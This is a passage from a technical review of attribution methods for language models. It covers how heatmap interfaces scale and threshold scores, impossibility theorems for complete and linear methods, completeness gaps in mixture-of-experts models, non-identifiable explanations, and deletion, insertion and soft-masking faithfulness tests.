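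The first total suggests that deleting the whole sentence would change the output little, assuming the effects are additive. The second shows that the output is sensitive to the sentence's contents, so deleting only the phrase about missed payments could change it considerably. Colouring the two phrases separately would show both facts, whereas a single colour for the sentence can show only one.

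An interface can also start from the input and colour the output. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes on-screen controls that adjust attributes of a text. For some controls, the interface compares each output token's probability with and without the control, and highlights stretches where the effect has the same sign. For controls that insert a chosen value into the prompt, GPT-5.3 instead searches the output for exact wording that corresponds to the value, so these highlights can indicate resemblance rather than influence.

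### Why something always glows

Three sentences in one prompt might have leave-one-out scores of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.3, while three in another have scores of 0.03, 0.015 and 0.003. If the program divides each set by its own maximum, both become 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the two maps look identical. But deleting the highest-scoring sentence makes the first response about 20 times less probable, and the second only 3% less probable.

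Inseq, an open-source library for making attribution maps, scales colours in this way by default. The largest score among the maps it is drawing sets the top of the scale, so a map drawn alone has a bright cell even if the prompt barely mattered. Maps drawn together share a scale, so the second map in the example above would look almost blank beside the first. It is therefore better to draw the maps from before and after an edit together. Inseq also prints the scores in the cells, and users can set the limits of the scale by hand.

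A designer could also set a minimum for the top of the scale. If full colour always stood for at least a tenfold change in probability, or about 2.3 in log-probability, a sentence with a score of 0.03 would get about 1% of full colour. This works only if the scores measure effect size in a known unit, and scores from AT2, CAGE and the gradient norm do not.

Thresholds raise the same issue. An interface that highlights the top three sentences will do so however low their scores are, and one that highlights everything above half the maximum will always highlight at least one. A fixed threshold, such as a change in probability by a factor of two, can leave the map blank, but it can also hide many small effects. Ten sentences with scores of 0.3 would all fall below it, although removing all ten would make the response about 20 times less probable if their effects add up.

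### Showing that none of the text mattered

A document can affect the output even when its map is blank. Leave-one-out can miss a fact that appears twice, and a gradient can miss a word whose effect has levelled off. The Learning Interpretability Tool guide warns that there is no simple way to tell such a word from one that has no effect.

To tell a user that none of the text mattered, an interface would have to remove the whole document and show the probability of the selected sentence with and without it. In the earlier example of two duplicate sentences, the probability would be 0.90 with the document and 0.10 without it, so the user would know that the blank map was misleading. If the two probabilities were nearly equal and the individual scores were also small, the interface could say that removing the document barely changes the sentence's probability. The interface needs both checks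 because a passage that raises the probability and another that lowers it can cancel out.

The extra check takes one run of the model. It would still miss information that reached the selected sentence through words the model had already written, such as the year of birth used to work out "He is 34 years old".

### Grids and flow diagrams

Inseq's usual display is a grid, with a column for each generated token and a row for each token that can receive a score. It shows every target at once, so the user doesn't have to click on them in turn. But a prompt of 500 tokens and a response of 100 need 50,000 cells, and nobody can read the prompt as ordinary text any more. Sequence Salience avoids this by colouring the running text, at the price of showing one target at a time. (The citation links in many assistants are simpler still, since they usually point to a source without any score.)

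The unit matters more in a grid, because users compare columns. Captum, another attribution library, lets users choose between probability and log-probability for methods that remove text, according to its documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*. Suppose removing a word lowers the probability of one output token from 0.90 to 0.80 and of another from 0.02 to 0.01. The first change is ten times larger in probability, but the second is about six times larger in log-probability (0.69 against 0.12), so the unit determines which column looks brighter.

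A flow diagram also shows the steps inside the model. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws the tokens side by side and stacks the model's layers above them. When the user clicks on a predicted token, the program traces back through the layers and draws only the connections whose estimated importance is above a threshold. Clicking on a connection shows which attention heads produced it.

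For each head, the tool shows the attention weights and a map of contributions. The weights always add up to 1, even for a head that hardly affected the prediction. The contributions add up to the head's importance at that step, which would be lost if they were scaled to a fixed total.

In one example, a small model completes the year a war ended, given that the war began in 1732. The tool shows that a block of neurons in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32. A prompt map could highlight "32", but it could not show that this block promotes later years.

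These diagrams quickly become crowded. Users of the LM Transparency Tool can raise the threshold to show fewer lines, so the same prediction can seem to have a simple route or a complicated one. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) use bands of varying width for a similar purpose in *InTraVisTo*. They found that complex attention patterns often made the diagram hard to read, so they let users keep only the largest contributions.

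InTraVisTo also lets users test their interpretation of the display by changing the model's internal representations. A Mistral model asked to reverse 13843234 wrote 43234381, swapping the 8 and the 3 near the end. The display showed an "8" in the output of one late layer, but that "8" did not reach the final prediction. When Brunello and colleagues inserted a representation of "8" at that stage, the model put the 8 and the 3 in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end. This showed that the representation could change the digit, though inserting it did not correct the whole answer.

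### Describing the map in words

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, add a written explanation for people who find heatmaps difficult. Their program, ELIA, computes a grid for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. It then gives an image of the grid and a list of the highest scores to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, which describes the pattern in prose.

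The prose can contain mistakes of its own, so ELIA checks it. Qwen splits its explanation into separate claims. A program compares claims about numbers with the attribution scores, and Qwen judges whether the more abstract claims are plausible given the data. To limit the risk of Qwen approving its own mistakes, Eidt and Feldhus give it fixed rules and use the program where they can. The check confirmed 59 of 68 claims about gradient maps, 56 of 61 about Integrated Gradients and 66 of 75 about maps made by removing tokens.

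These figures, between 87 and 92%, measure agreement between the prose and the map. If the map is wrong about the model, an accurate description of the map will be wrong about the model too. The checker can also mark claims as verified when the scores don't establish them. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Qwen wrote that the word "of" had helped ensure the answer "Paris". The checker marked this as verified because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. A score above the threshold doesn't show that the word helped ensure the answer.

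Another threshold in the same example was 0.16, exactly half the map's highest score. If ELIA sets its thresholds relative to each map, some token will always count as significant, however little the prompt mattered, and the prose will describe that token as influential.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science students. The students rated the heatmap page below two other pages about the model's internal workings, and gave its ease of use a median of 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study. Novices still averaged 95% on the comprehension questions, and the most experienced users 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the written explanations helped beginners. But no group saw the displays without the explanations, and questions that almost everyone answers correctly cannot show much difference between groups, so the explanations may have made little difference.

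## Theory: what an attribution score can and cannot establish

A reader can draw a false conclusion from an attribution map even when the program has computed the scores correctly and coloured the text sensibly. Some of these mistakes result from how the scores are defined, so more computation would not prevent them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing when its scores are used to infer how a model behaves, provided the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet that condition. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two functions, the model's scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have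 both properties.

### A positive score on a falling curve

One input is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0, the real input 1, and the model

$$f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Integrated Gradients can give a feature a positive score even when increasing that feature would lower the output. Suppose the output is 4x − 3x², the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x gets a score of +1. But the slope, 4 − 6x, is −2 at the input, and raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.77. The score is positive because Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path from baseline to input, and along that path the output climbs to 4/3 at x = 2/3 before falling to 1.

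Other complete methods give the same score, as long as they assign zero to inputs with no effect. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that when the output depends on a single input, these conditions force that input's score to be f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Shapley values therefore also give +1.

Many other functions get this score too. Consider the family

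$$f(x) = s\,x + c\,x(1-x)$$

The second term is zero at both ends, so the score is always s, but the slope at the input is s − c. With s = 1, the choice of c gives these functions:

| c | Function | Score of x | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4x² − 3x | +1 | +5 |
| 0 | x | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 2x − x² | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4x − 3x² | +1 | −2 |

Suppose a reader sees the score of +1 and must say whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. If she answers "raise" with probability q, she is right with probability q when the model is x, and with probability 1 − q when it is 4x − 3x². The average of these two probabilities is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss. The same holds for any other score s, because the family contains both a rising and a falling function with that score.

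The argument also depends on the class of models being rich. If every possible model were a straight line, c would be zero and the score would determine the slope exactly. The argument extends to models with many inputs because the scoring method is linear. Adding a function of the other inputs to f leaves the score of x unchanged, so the ambiguity remains however large the model is.

### What people want to do with the scores

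Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to common uses of attribution. One, discussed above, is describing how a model behaves near an input. Another is algorithmic recourse, which means advising someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, how to get a different decision. In the example, a score of +1 suggests raising x, but lowering x to 2/3 would increase the output by a third.

People also use scores to look for spurious features, which a model should not rely on, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. But a feature can score zero even when the model uses it. With s = 0 and c = 3, the function is 3x(1 − x). The score of x at x = 1 is zero, although the output reaches 0.75 at x = 0.5 and is falling steeply at x = 1.

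Their advice is to define the task concretely and then evaluate the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. The developer with the faulty quiche prompt in effect did this by correcting the pasted line and running the prompt again. For a question about frequency, such as how often a decision would change if the name in an application were different, the developer could try many names and count. A standard bound from statistics gives the number of runs needed to estimate such a share within ε with an error risk of δ:

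$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, about 740 runs are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 18,400 for a margin of 1 point. Both are far more than the 32 runs ContextCite uses, and each count is for a single question. A heatmap looks more efficient because it seems to answer many questions at once.

### What the theorem does not rule out

A score of +1 is still correct as a measure of how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. If the baseline is the prompt without the document, that may be exactly what the user wants to know. The theorem therefore does not rule out every use of attribution maps.

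It also does not cover methods that are not complete. The plain gradient, which is not complete, gives −2 in the example, and this is correct for a small enough step. For larger steps, the gradient can also mislead. At x = 0.5 the gradient is +1, but increasing x to 1 lowers the output from 1.25 to 1. Leave-one-out is not complete either, as the zero scores of the two duplicate sentences show.

A sentence in a prompt is either present or absent, so it can't be increased slightly the way an income can. The closest counterpart to a small increase is a rewrite. A map made by deleting sentences shows only what happens without them, so someone who plans to reword an instruction has to test the new wording.

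The theorem also concerns what a method can guarantee, not how often it goes wrong. In the family above, if s and c are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the score and the slope have opposite signs in a quarter of cases. If the coefficients of x and x² are drawn this way instead, the share is about a tenth. The error rate in practice depends on which models people build and which inputs they examine, so only experiments can measure it.

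Taimeskhanov and Garreau also give a condition under which the score is a good guide to the slope. For a smooth model, any complete and linear method that gives zero to irrelevant inputs produces the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. In the example, the score of +1 is −2 plus a remainder of 3. Under a further continuity condition, they prove an upper bound on the remainder that shrinks as the model's curvature decreases. If the model is almost straight between baseline and input, the remainder nearly disappears. They consider the usual requirements too restrictive, and their own framework keeps linearity but drops completeness.

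### The Attribution Contract

If the task has to come first, someone has to say what the task is, and for a model that writes text this takes several decisions. Nguyen calls the full set of decisions an Attribution Contract. Its five elements spell SCOPE:

| Element | What it specifies | In Nguyen's first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | The logit of a generated token |
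| Conditioning | What stays fixed | Nothing |
| Output | The text to explain | Each token of the answer in turn |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The prompt and the generated prefix |

The practitioner misread a map with these settings when they blamed an invented fact on the summary's own words and ruled out the source document as the cause. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy, in which a reader treats the scores of the model's own earlier words as evidence about what the prompt contributed.

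To estimate how large this mistake could be, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each, and used Integrated Gradients to attribute each answer token. By absolute value, the generated prefix received 29% of the total score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat-format markers, much of it to the opening marker, which receives score despite carrying no content. With the markers excluded, the generated prefix has 45% of the total and the question 39%. These shares are for short factual answers. The prefix could take a larger share in a long summary, where most tokens follow a much longer prefix.

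Nguyen then changed one element at a time and compared how the maps ranked the prompt's tokens:

| Maps compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix can receive a score, prefix held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit, log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit, probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability, probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

An overlap of 0.56 means that, on average, fewer than three of the five highest-ranked tokens are the same. The last row is the most surprising, because a token's log-probability rises whenever its probability does. The gradients explain the difference. Writing z for the logit of the generated token and k for the tokens in the vocabulary,

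$$\nabla \log p = \nabla z - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

Switching from log-probability to probability multiplies every gradient at a given point by the token's probability p, so a plain gradient map would keep its ranking. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path on which p changes, so the probability version gives more weight to the parts of the path where p is higher.

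Some of the disagreement may also come from approximation error, which was considerable for this model. Comparing two maps of the same quantity, computed with different numbers of steps, would show how much.

### Scores that do not add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch to other experts, and the output can jump, which gradients do not capture. For example, a function that equals x below 0.5 and x + 1 from there on rises by 2 between 0 and 1, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients accounts for only half of the change.

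Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change, as a share of that change, on 60 of the questions. When the router could choose experts again at every step, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choice to the experts it had used for the real input, the median gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Fixing the choice gave a smaller gap on all 60 questions with 50 steps and on 57 with 200. The same program was almost exact on a linear model, where the right answer is known, so a simple programming error is unlikely to have caused the gap. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models showed a similar pattern.

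Freezing the router improves the sum because the scores then describe a slightly different model. If a word in the prompt matters because it changes which experts process the text, these scores leave that effect out. The circuit graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku have a similar gap because they hold the attention weights fixed.

Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a model that fills in masked text over several rounds. Its gap generally shrank as the number of steps grew, reaching 13% with 2,048 steps in one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause.

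Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients is not complete on OLMoE, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it there. That does not guarantee that the method works. Deletion and insertion tests, which remove tokens or put them back in order of their scores, provide more useful evidence. The rankings beat random ones for 91% of the target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to these results, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. Rejecting every map whose scores fail to add up would therefore discard many informative rankings. Beating a random order is a low standard, though, and is little help in judging which of two sensible methods is better.

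Sampling can also break completeness. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines Shapley values computed from answers that a language model generates anew each time the formula uses a combination of sources. Some combinations are used more than once, and their terms should cancel when the scores are added. With two sources, the value for "first source only" appears in both scores, once multiplied by +½ and once by −½. If one draw gives 2.2 and the next gives 2.0, the sum is off by 0.1. Storing the first answer and reusing it restores completeness, but if that answer was unusual, the scores add up to the wrong total.

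### Several explanations for one computation

We have seen that many models can fit the same attribution score. Even when we can inspect a model fully, many explanations can fit it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which method their network used and which part of the network carried it out. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible part.

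Eighty-five parts of the network reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and each allowed 536 consistent interpretations on average. A search in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures, found 159 places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as one of the procedures would, including matches for both.

In other networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. A language model is much larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't assume these counts apply to it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

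*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), is named after a brain-scan experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper gives a simple example in which three explanations fit the same behavior. An input X, either 0 or 1, is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output is correct with A alone, B alone, or both together. Choosing the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B.

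If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. An explanation that contains only A fails when B is set to 1. Only the explanation with both nodes matches the network in both cases. In the paper's terms, the original question was non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence allowed several answers, and richer questions made it identifiable.

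The two sentences that state the same fact are an example of this, since only deleting both distinguishes them from an irrelevant document. When no such test is available, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. For a map, this could mean telling the reader that either sentence would be enough, instead of highlighting one or giving each half the credit.

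Another approach is to score features in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that group scores can succeed. In the duplicate example, one score for the pair exactly describes the effect of removing both sentences. But someone still has to know which sentences belong together, and the group's score does not show that either sentence alone would have been enough.

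Retraining adds another source of ambiguity. If two features carry the same information, one version of a model may rely more on the first and an equally accurate version on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. A faithful ranking that orders the pair has to change with the model, so it can't be stable. Leaving the pair unranked preserves both properties. The computer-checked proof concerns a ranking meant to hold across versions, so a map can still be right about the particular model that wrote an answer. But a company that updates its model should expect some highlights to move even when the answers stay the same.

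A control with random networks can catch a cruder error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests repeating the analysis on B copies of the network with scrambled weights. If m of them yield explanations that fit at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

One control applies the same explanation method to the trained model and to scrambled copies of it, then tests whether the explanation fits the trained model better. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048. For attribution, fit could be measured by how well the scores match the effects of actual interventions. In one demonstration, simple classifiers could read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, better than chance, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on scrambled copies. The control exposes explanations that would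 have appeared without any learned mechanism, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both pass.

### What to report with a map

A survey from July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, turns such concerns into a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution. Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal, not an established standard. Filled in for ContextCite's map of the Antarctica answer, it might look like this:

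| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and score | Llama-3-8B; logit of the response's probability |
| Features and display | 98 sentences; state how scores become colours |
| Baseline | No single one; random versions of the text |
| Meaning of absence | The program deletes the sentence's tokens |
| Sampling | 32 random subsets, each keeping about half the sentences |
| Properties the method guarantees | Linear surrogate; no guarantee that scores add up to the total effect |
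| Randomness | Seeds, and how far the weights vary between repeats |
| Sanity check | The map from a model with scrambled weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Accuracy on held-back ablations; change under small edits |
| Known failure modes | Credit split among duplicates; pronouns cut off from their sentences |

When a model depends on only one input, as in the example with +1, all complete methods that give irrelevant inputs zero produce the same scores, and they can all mislead the reader about the slope. The survey's claim that the impossibility theorem shows disagreement between methods is unavoidable is therefore looser than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

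Sarpong and Commey designed the checklist for models that make a single prediction, and they treat attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. Unlike Nguyen's contract, the ten-item checklist does not explicitly require reporting which of the model's own words were held fixed. Someone reporting an attribution for the sentence "He is 34 years old" could fill in every line of the table without mentioning that the method had held "He was born in 1990" fixed.

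## Removal tests: does the output change when highlighted text is taken out

Researchers commonly compare attribution methods on hundreds of prompts by removing the text that each method scores highest and checking how far the probability of the output falls. The results depend on how they remove the text, how much they remove and what they measure.

### How to score a map by removing text

Suppose a prompt has four sentences, and a map ranks them A, B, C, D from most to least important. With the full prompt, the model gives its original answer a probability of 0.80. A tester can delete the sentences in ranked order, or start with none and add them in the same order.

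| Step | Left after deleting | Probability | Present after adding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.80 | None | 0.05 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.40 | A | 0.45 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.10 | A, B | 0.76 |
| 3 | D | 0.08 | A, B, C | 0.78 |
| 4 | None | 0.05 | A, B, C, D | 0.80 |

Plotting the two columns of probabilities gives a deletion curve and an insertion curve. With a good map, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. Testers usually report the area under each curve, which here is 0.25 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.60 for insertion (higher is better). Reversing the ranking would swap the two numbers.

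Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each measure the effect of a single cut. Deleting the top two sentences lowers the probability by 0.70, which is the map's comprehensiveness. Keeping only those two lowers it by 0.04, which is its sufficiency, where a smaller number is better. Papers differ on whether high or low scores are better. Rezaee and colleagues measure how much of the original statement survives each cut, so they want high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

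A map's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can differ widely. In the earlier example of two duplicate sentences, a map that highlights only one has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because the model can still use the other sentence when the highlighted one is removed.

The top-k log-probability drop is a form of comprehensiveness that uses logarithms:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus \text{top-}k})$$

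The last term is the log-probability of the output after deleting the k highest-scoring sources. In the example, the top-2 drop is log(0.80/0.10), or about 2.1. No method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out at k = 1, because leave-one-out deletes each source in turn and ranks the one that causes the largest drop first. With larger k, other methods can produce larger drops, because leave-one-out gives duplicates a score of zero.

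All these measures depend mostly on the highest-ranked sources. The linear datamodeling score tests the whole map. The tester draws m random subsets of the sources, S₁ to S_m, and predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps. The result is the rank correlation ρ between the predictions and the measured probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left( \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S_j} a_i \Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{ p(y \mid x_{S_j}) \Big\}_{j=1}^{m} \right)$$

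Suppose the map gives A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 0.2 and 0.1. For the prompts {A}, {A, B}, {B, C, D} and {C, D}, it predicts 3, 5, 2.3 and 0.3. The measured probabilities are 0.45, 0.76, 0.40 and 0.10, which are in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. A map that gave 3 to C, 2 to D, 0.2 to A and 0.1 to B would get −0.6. Because only the order counts, a map can reach a correlation of 1 even if its scores have no unit, like those of AT2.

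### ContextCite and AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to random ablations, with leave-one-out, average attention, the gradient norm and similarity of meaning. They used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: news summaries, questions about a whole Wikipedia article, and questions whose answers combine several short documents. They scored each sentence of a response separately, deleting the one, three or five source sentences that each method ranked highest.

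With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four methods it was compared with, and more ablations could improve it. Average attention came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use attention without testing it first, because users can't tell from the attention weights alone that they are less informative in one model than in the other.

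ContextCite also outperformed the other methods on Mistral-7B, and on Llama-3-70B in a smaller test with two of the datasets. Its linear datamodeling scores were lower with single words as sources than with sentences, though it still matched or beat the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a sum of separate effects fits words less well because a statement may depend on many words at once, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

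The ContextCite paper also compares its method with Kernel SHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of formula but gives the most weight to prompts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. The sentences ContextCite found were more influential, especially when both methods had few ablations to work with. This is a good reason to prefer ContextCite when few ablations are possible, but it doesn't show that accurately computed Shapley values would be worse.

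Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head. They took 400 examples from each of four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and from each of two more for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. They deleted the top five sources and also computed linear datamodeling scores. AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm. It performed about as well as ContextCite-style fits that used many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did badly. The attention weights in the Phi models therefore contain usable information about influence, but averaging over all the heads hides it.

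### CAGE and maps of direct influence

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* tests whether CAGE, which traces influence through the model's earlier sentences, improves on maps of direct influence. For each of five base methods, Walker and Ewetz drew both kinds of map from the same scores. They replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring one, and measured the area under the deletion curve. They report the plain area as RISE and a second measure, MAS, that also accounts for the size of the scores.

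CAGE had the better average in all 40 comparisons on long-context question answering and fact listing with the two 8-billion-parameter models. It also had the better average in all 40 comparisons on math problems, and in all 40 on question answering and fact listing with smaller models. The average improvements in these three sets were 11%, 16% and 11%, respectively. The table gives the RISE results, where lower is better, for the math problems on the two larger models.

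| Base method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Context Length Probing | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.218 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

(Context Length Probing removes one sentence at a time, like leave-one-out, but measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens.)

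The direction of the result is very consistent, but 120 wins are less evidence than they seem, because the comparisons share prompts, models and deletions. The gains are large for leave-one-out and ReAGent but small for Integrated Gradients. On Llama 3 8B, the choice of base method matters far more than the tracing. Integrated Gradients with CAGE is still much worse than Context Length Probing without it.

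Each figure is an average over 500 prompts, and results varied widely between prompts. For Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation was 0.11 without CAGE and 0.13 with it, while the average gain from CAGE was 0.017. A user looking at a single map therefore can't assume that the CAGE version is better.

The result also depends on which words' probability the test measures. If it measures the whole response, deleting a sentence that the model used only in its first step will affect the result, which favours a map that traces influence through the steps. If the test keeps the earlier steps fixed and measures only the final answer, the same deletion may have little effect, and a map of direct influence should do better. The two maps show different kinds of influence, so a single deletion test can't establish which is more faithful in general.

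### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they produce inputs unlike the ordinary text a model learns from. If deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" changes the prediction, the cause could be the missing country or the fact that "The capital of is" is ungrammatical. An attribution method might then score well by highlighting words whose removal breaks the sentence, even if those words contain little information.

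The objection is strongest against tests that delete single words. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, although it can change what a pronoun refers to. CAGE's tests fall between these two cases, because they remove whole sentences but leave end-of-text markers in the middle of the prompt.

In *ICE* (2026), the same token-level evaluation gave results up to 44 percentage points apart depending on whether the program deleted the text or replaced it with retrieved text. In 18 of the 56 English test configurations that used deletion, the maps were "anti-faithful", meaning they did worse than random baselines. A published faithfulness score for words therefore means little without the removal method and a random baseline.

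*ICE* acknowledges that replacing words can preserve some of the relevant information and so make a map look less faithful than it is. For example, a program that replaces "terrible" in a film review with a word from another review may insert "awful", and the prediction won't change even though "terrible" mattered.

A more careful form of replacement averages over all the words that could have stood there. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* defines the probability of the output without token i as

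$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(y \mid x_{i \to v})\; p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where x_{i→v} is the prompt with token v in place of token i. In the example, the sum would include "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is", each weighted by how likely that country is in that position. Every prompt in the sum is complete, and nonsensical ones get almost no weight. But a vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, so a full sum would need that many prompts for a single position. It is also much harder to list the possible replacements for a whole sentence.

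Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, change the model instead of the test. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to fill in masked text, so the model has learned that a mask means there is no information at that position. They argue that masking input is therefore a normal case for this model. A mask also shows that something is missing, so if the sentence about Charlie were masked instead of deleted, the model could still allow for "he" being someone in the hidden text.

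This is the most direct answer to the objection, but it may not cover every removal. Such training usually masks each token independently with some probability, which mostly produces scattered gaps and would rarely mask a whole 20-token sentence in otherwise complete text. Even with half of all tokens masked, the chance that a given 20-token sentence disappears completely is about one in a million. The answer also applies only to models trained this way, and most people use other models. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the loss in capability seems moderate.

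Removal tests can mislead even when the shortened prompt reads naturally. In the biography tests by Rezaee and colleagues, the models could still write plausible sentences from memory without the relevant facts in the prompt. This limits how much any removal can change the output, so a small change may reflect the model's memory rather than a bad map.

### Soft masking, and scores that reward keeping more words

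Another reply to the objection is to avoid a sharp cut between kept and removed words. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed two such measures in 2024, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. The program first scales a map's scores to lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, it keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. For Soft-NC it does the reverse, removing each word with a probability equal to its score. It then measures the distance between the model's new next-token probabilities p′ and the original ones p:

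$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \Big[ \sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2 \Big]^{1/2}$$

D is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Writing D_blank for the distance when the whole input is zero, the measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_{\text{blank}} - D_{\text{kept}})}{D_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{removed}}}{D_{\text{blank}}}$$

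If a blank input gives a distance of 0.60 and the kept words give 0.15, Soft-NS is 0.75. Higher is better for both measures.

Soft masking uses the whole range of scores, but it only weakly answers the objection about strange inputs. The masking is soft only in how it is sampled, and each draw still contains words with an embedding of zero, which corresponds to no real word.

Huang and Chan found another flaw. Suppose one map gives every word in a ten-word text a score of 0.8, and another gives every word 0.2. Neither map ranks any word above another. But the sufficiency test keeps an average of eight words for the first map and two for the second, so the first will normally get a higher Soft-NS. The comprehensiveness test removes an average of eight words for the first map and two for the second, so the first will normally score higher on that test too.

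This happened on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, where random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, with 0.138 while keeping 62 words.

Their corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, make every map keep or remove the same expected share of words, π. The program raises all of a map's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

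$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

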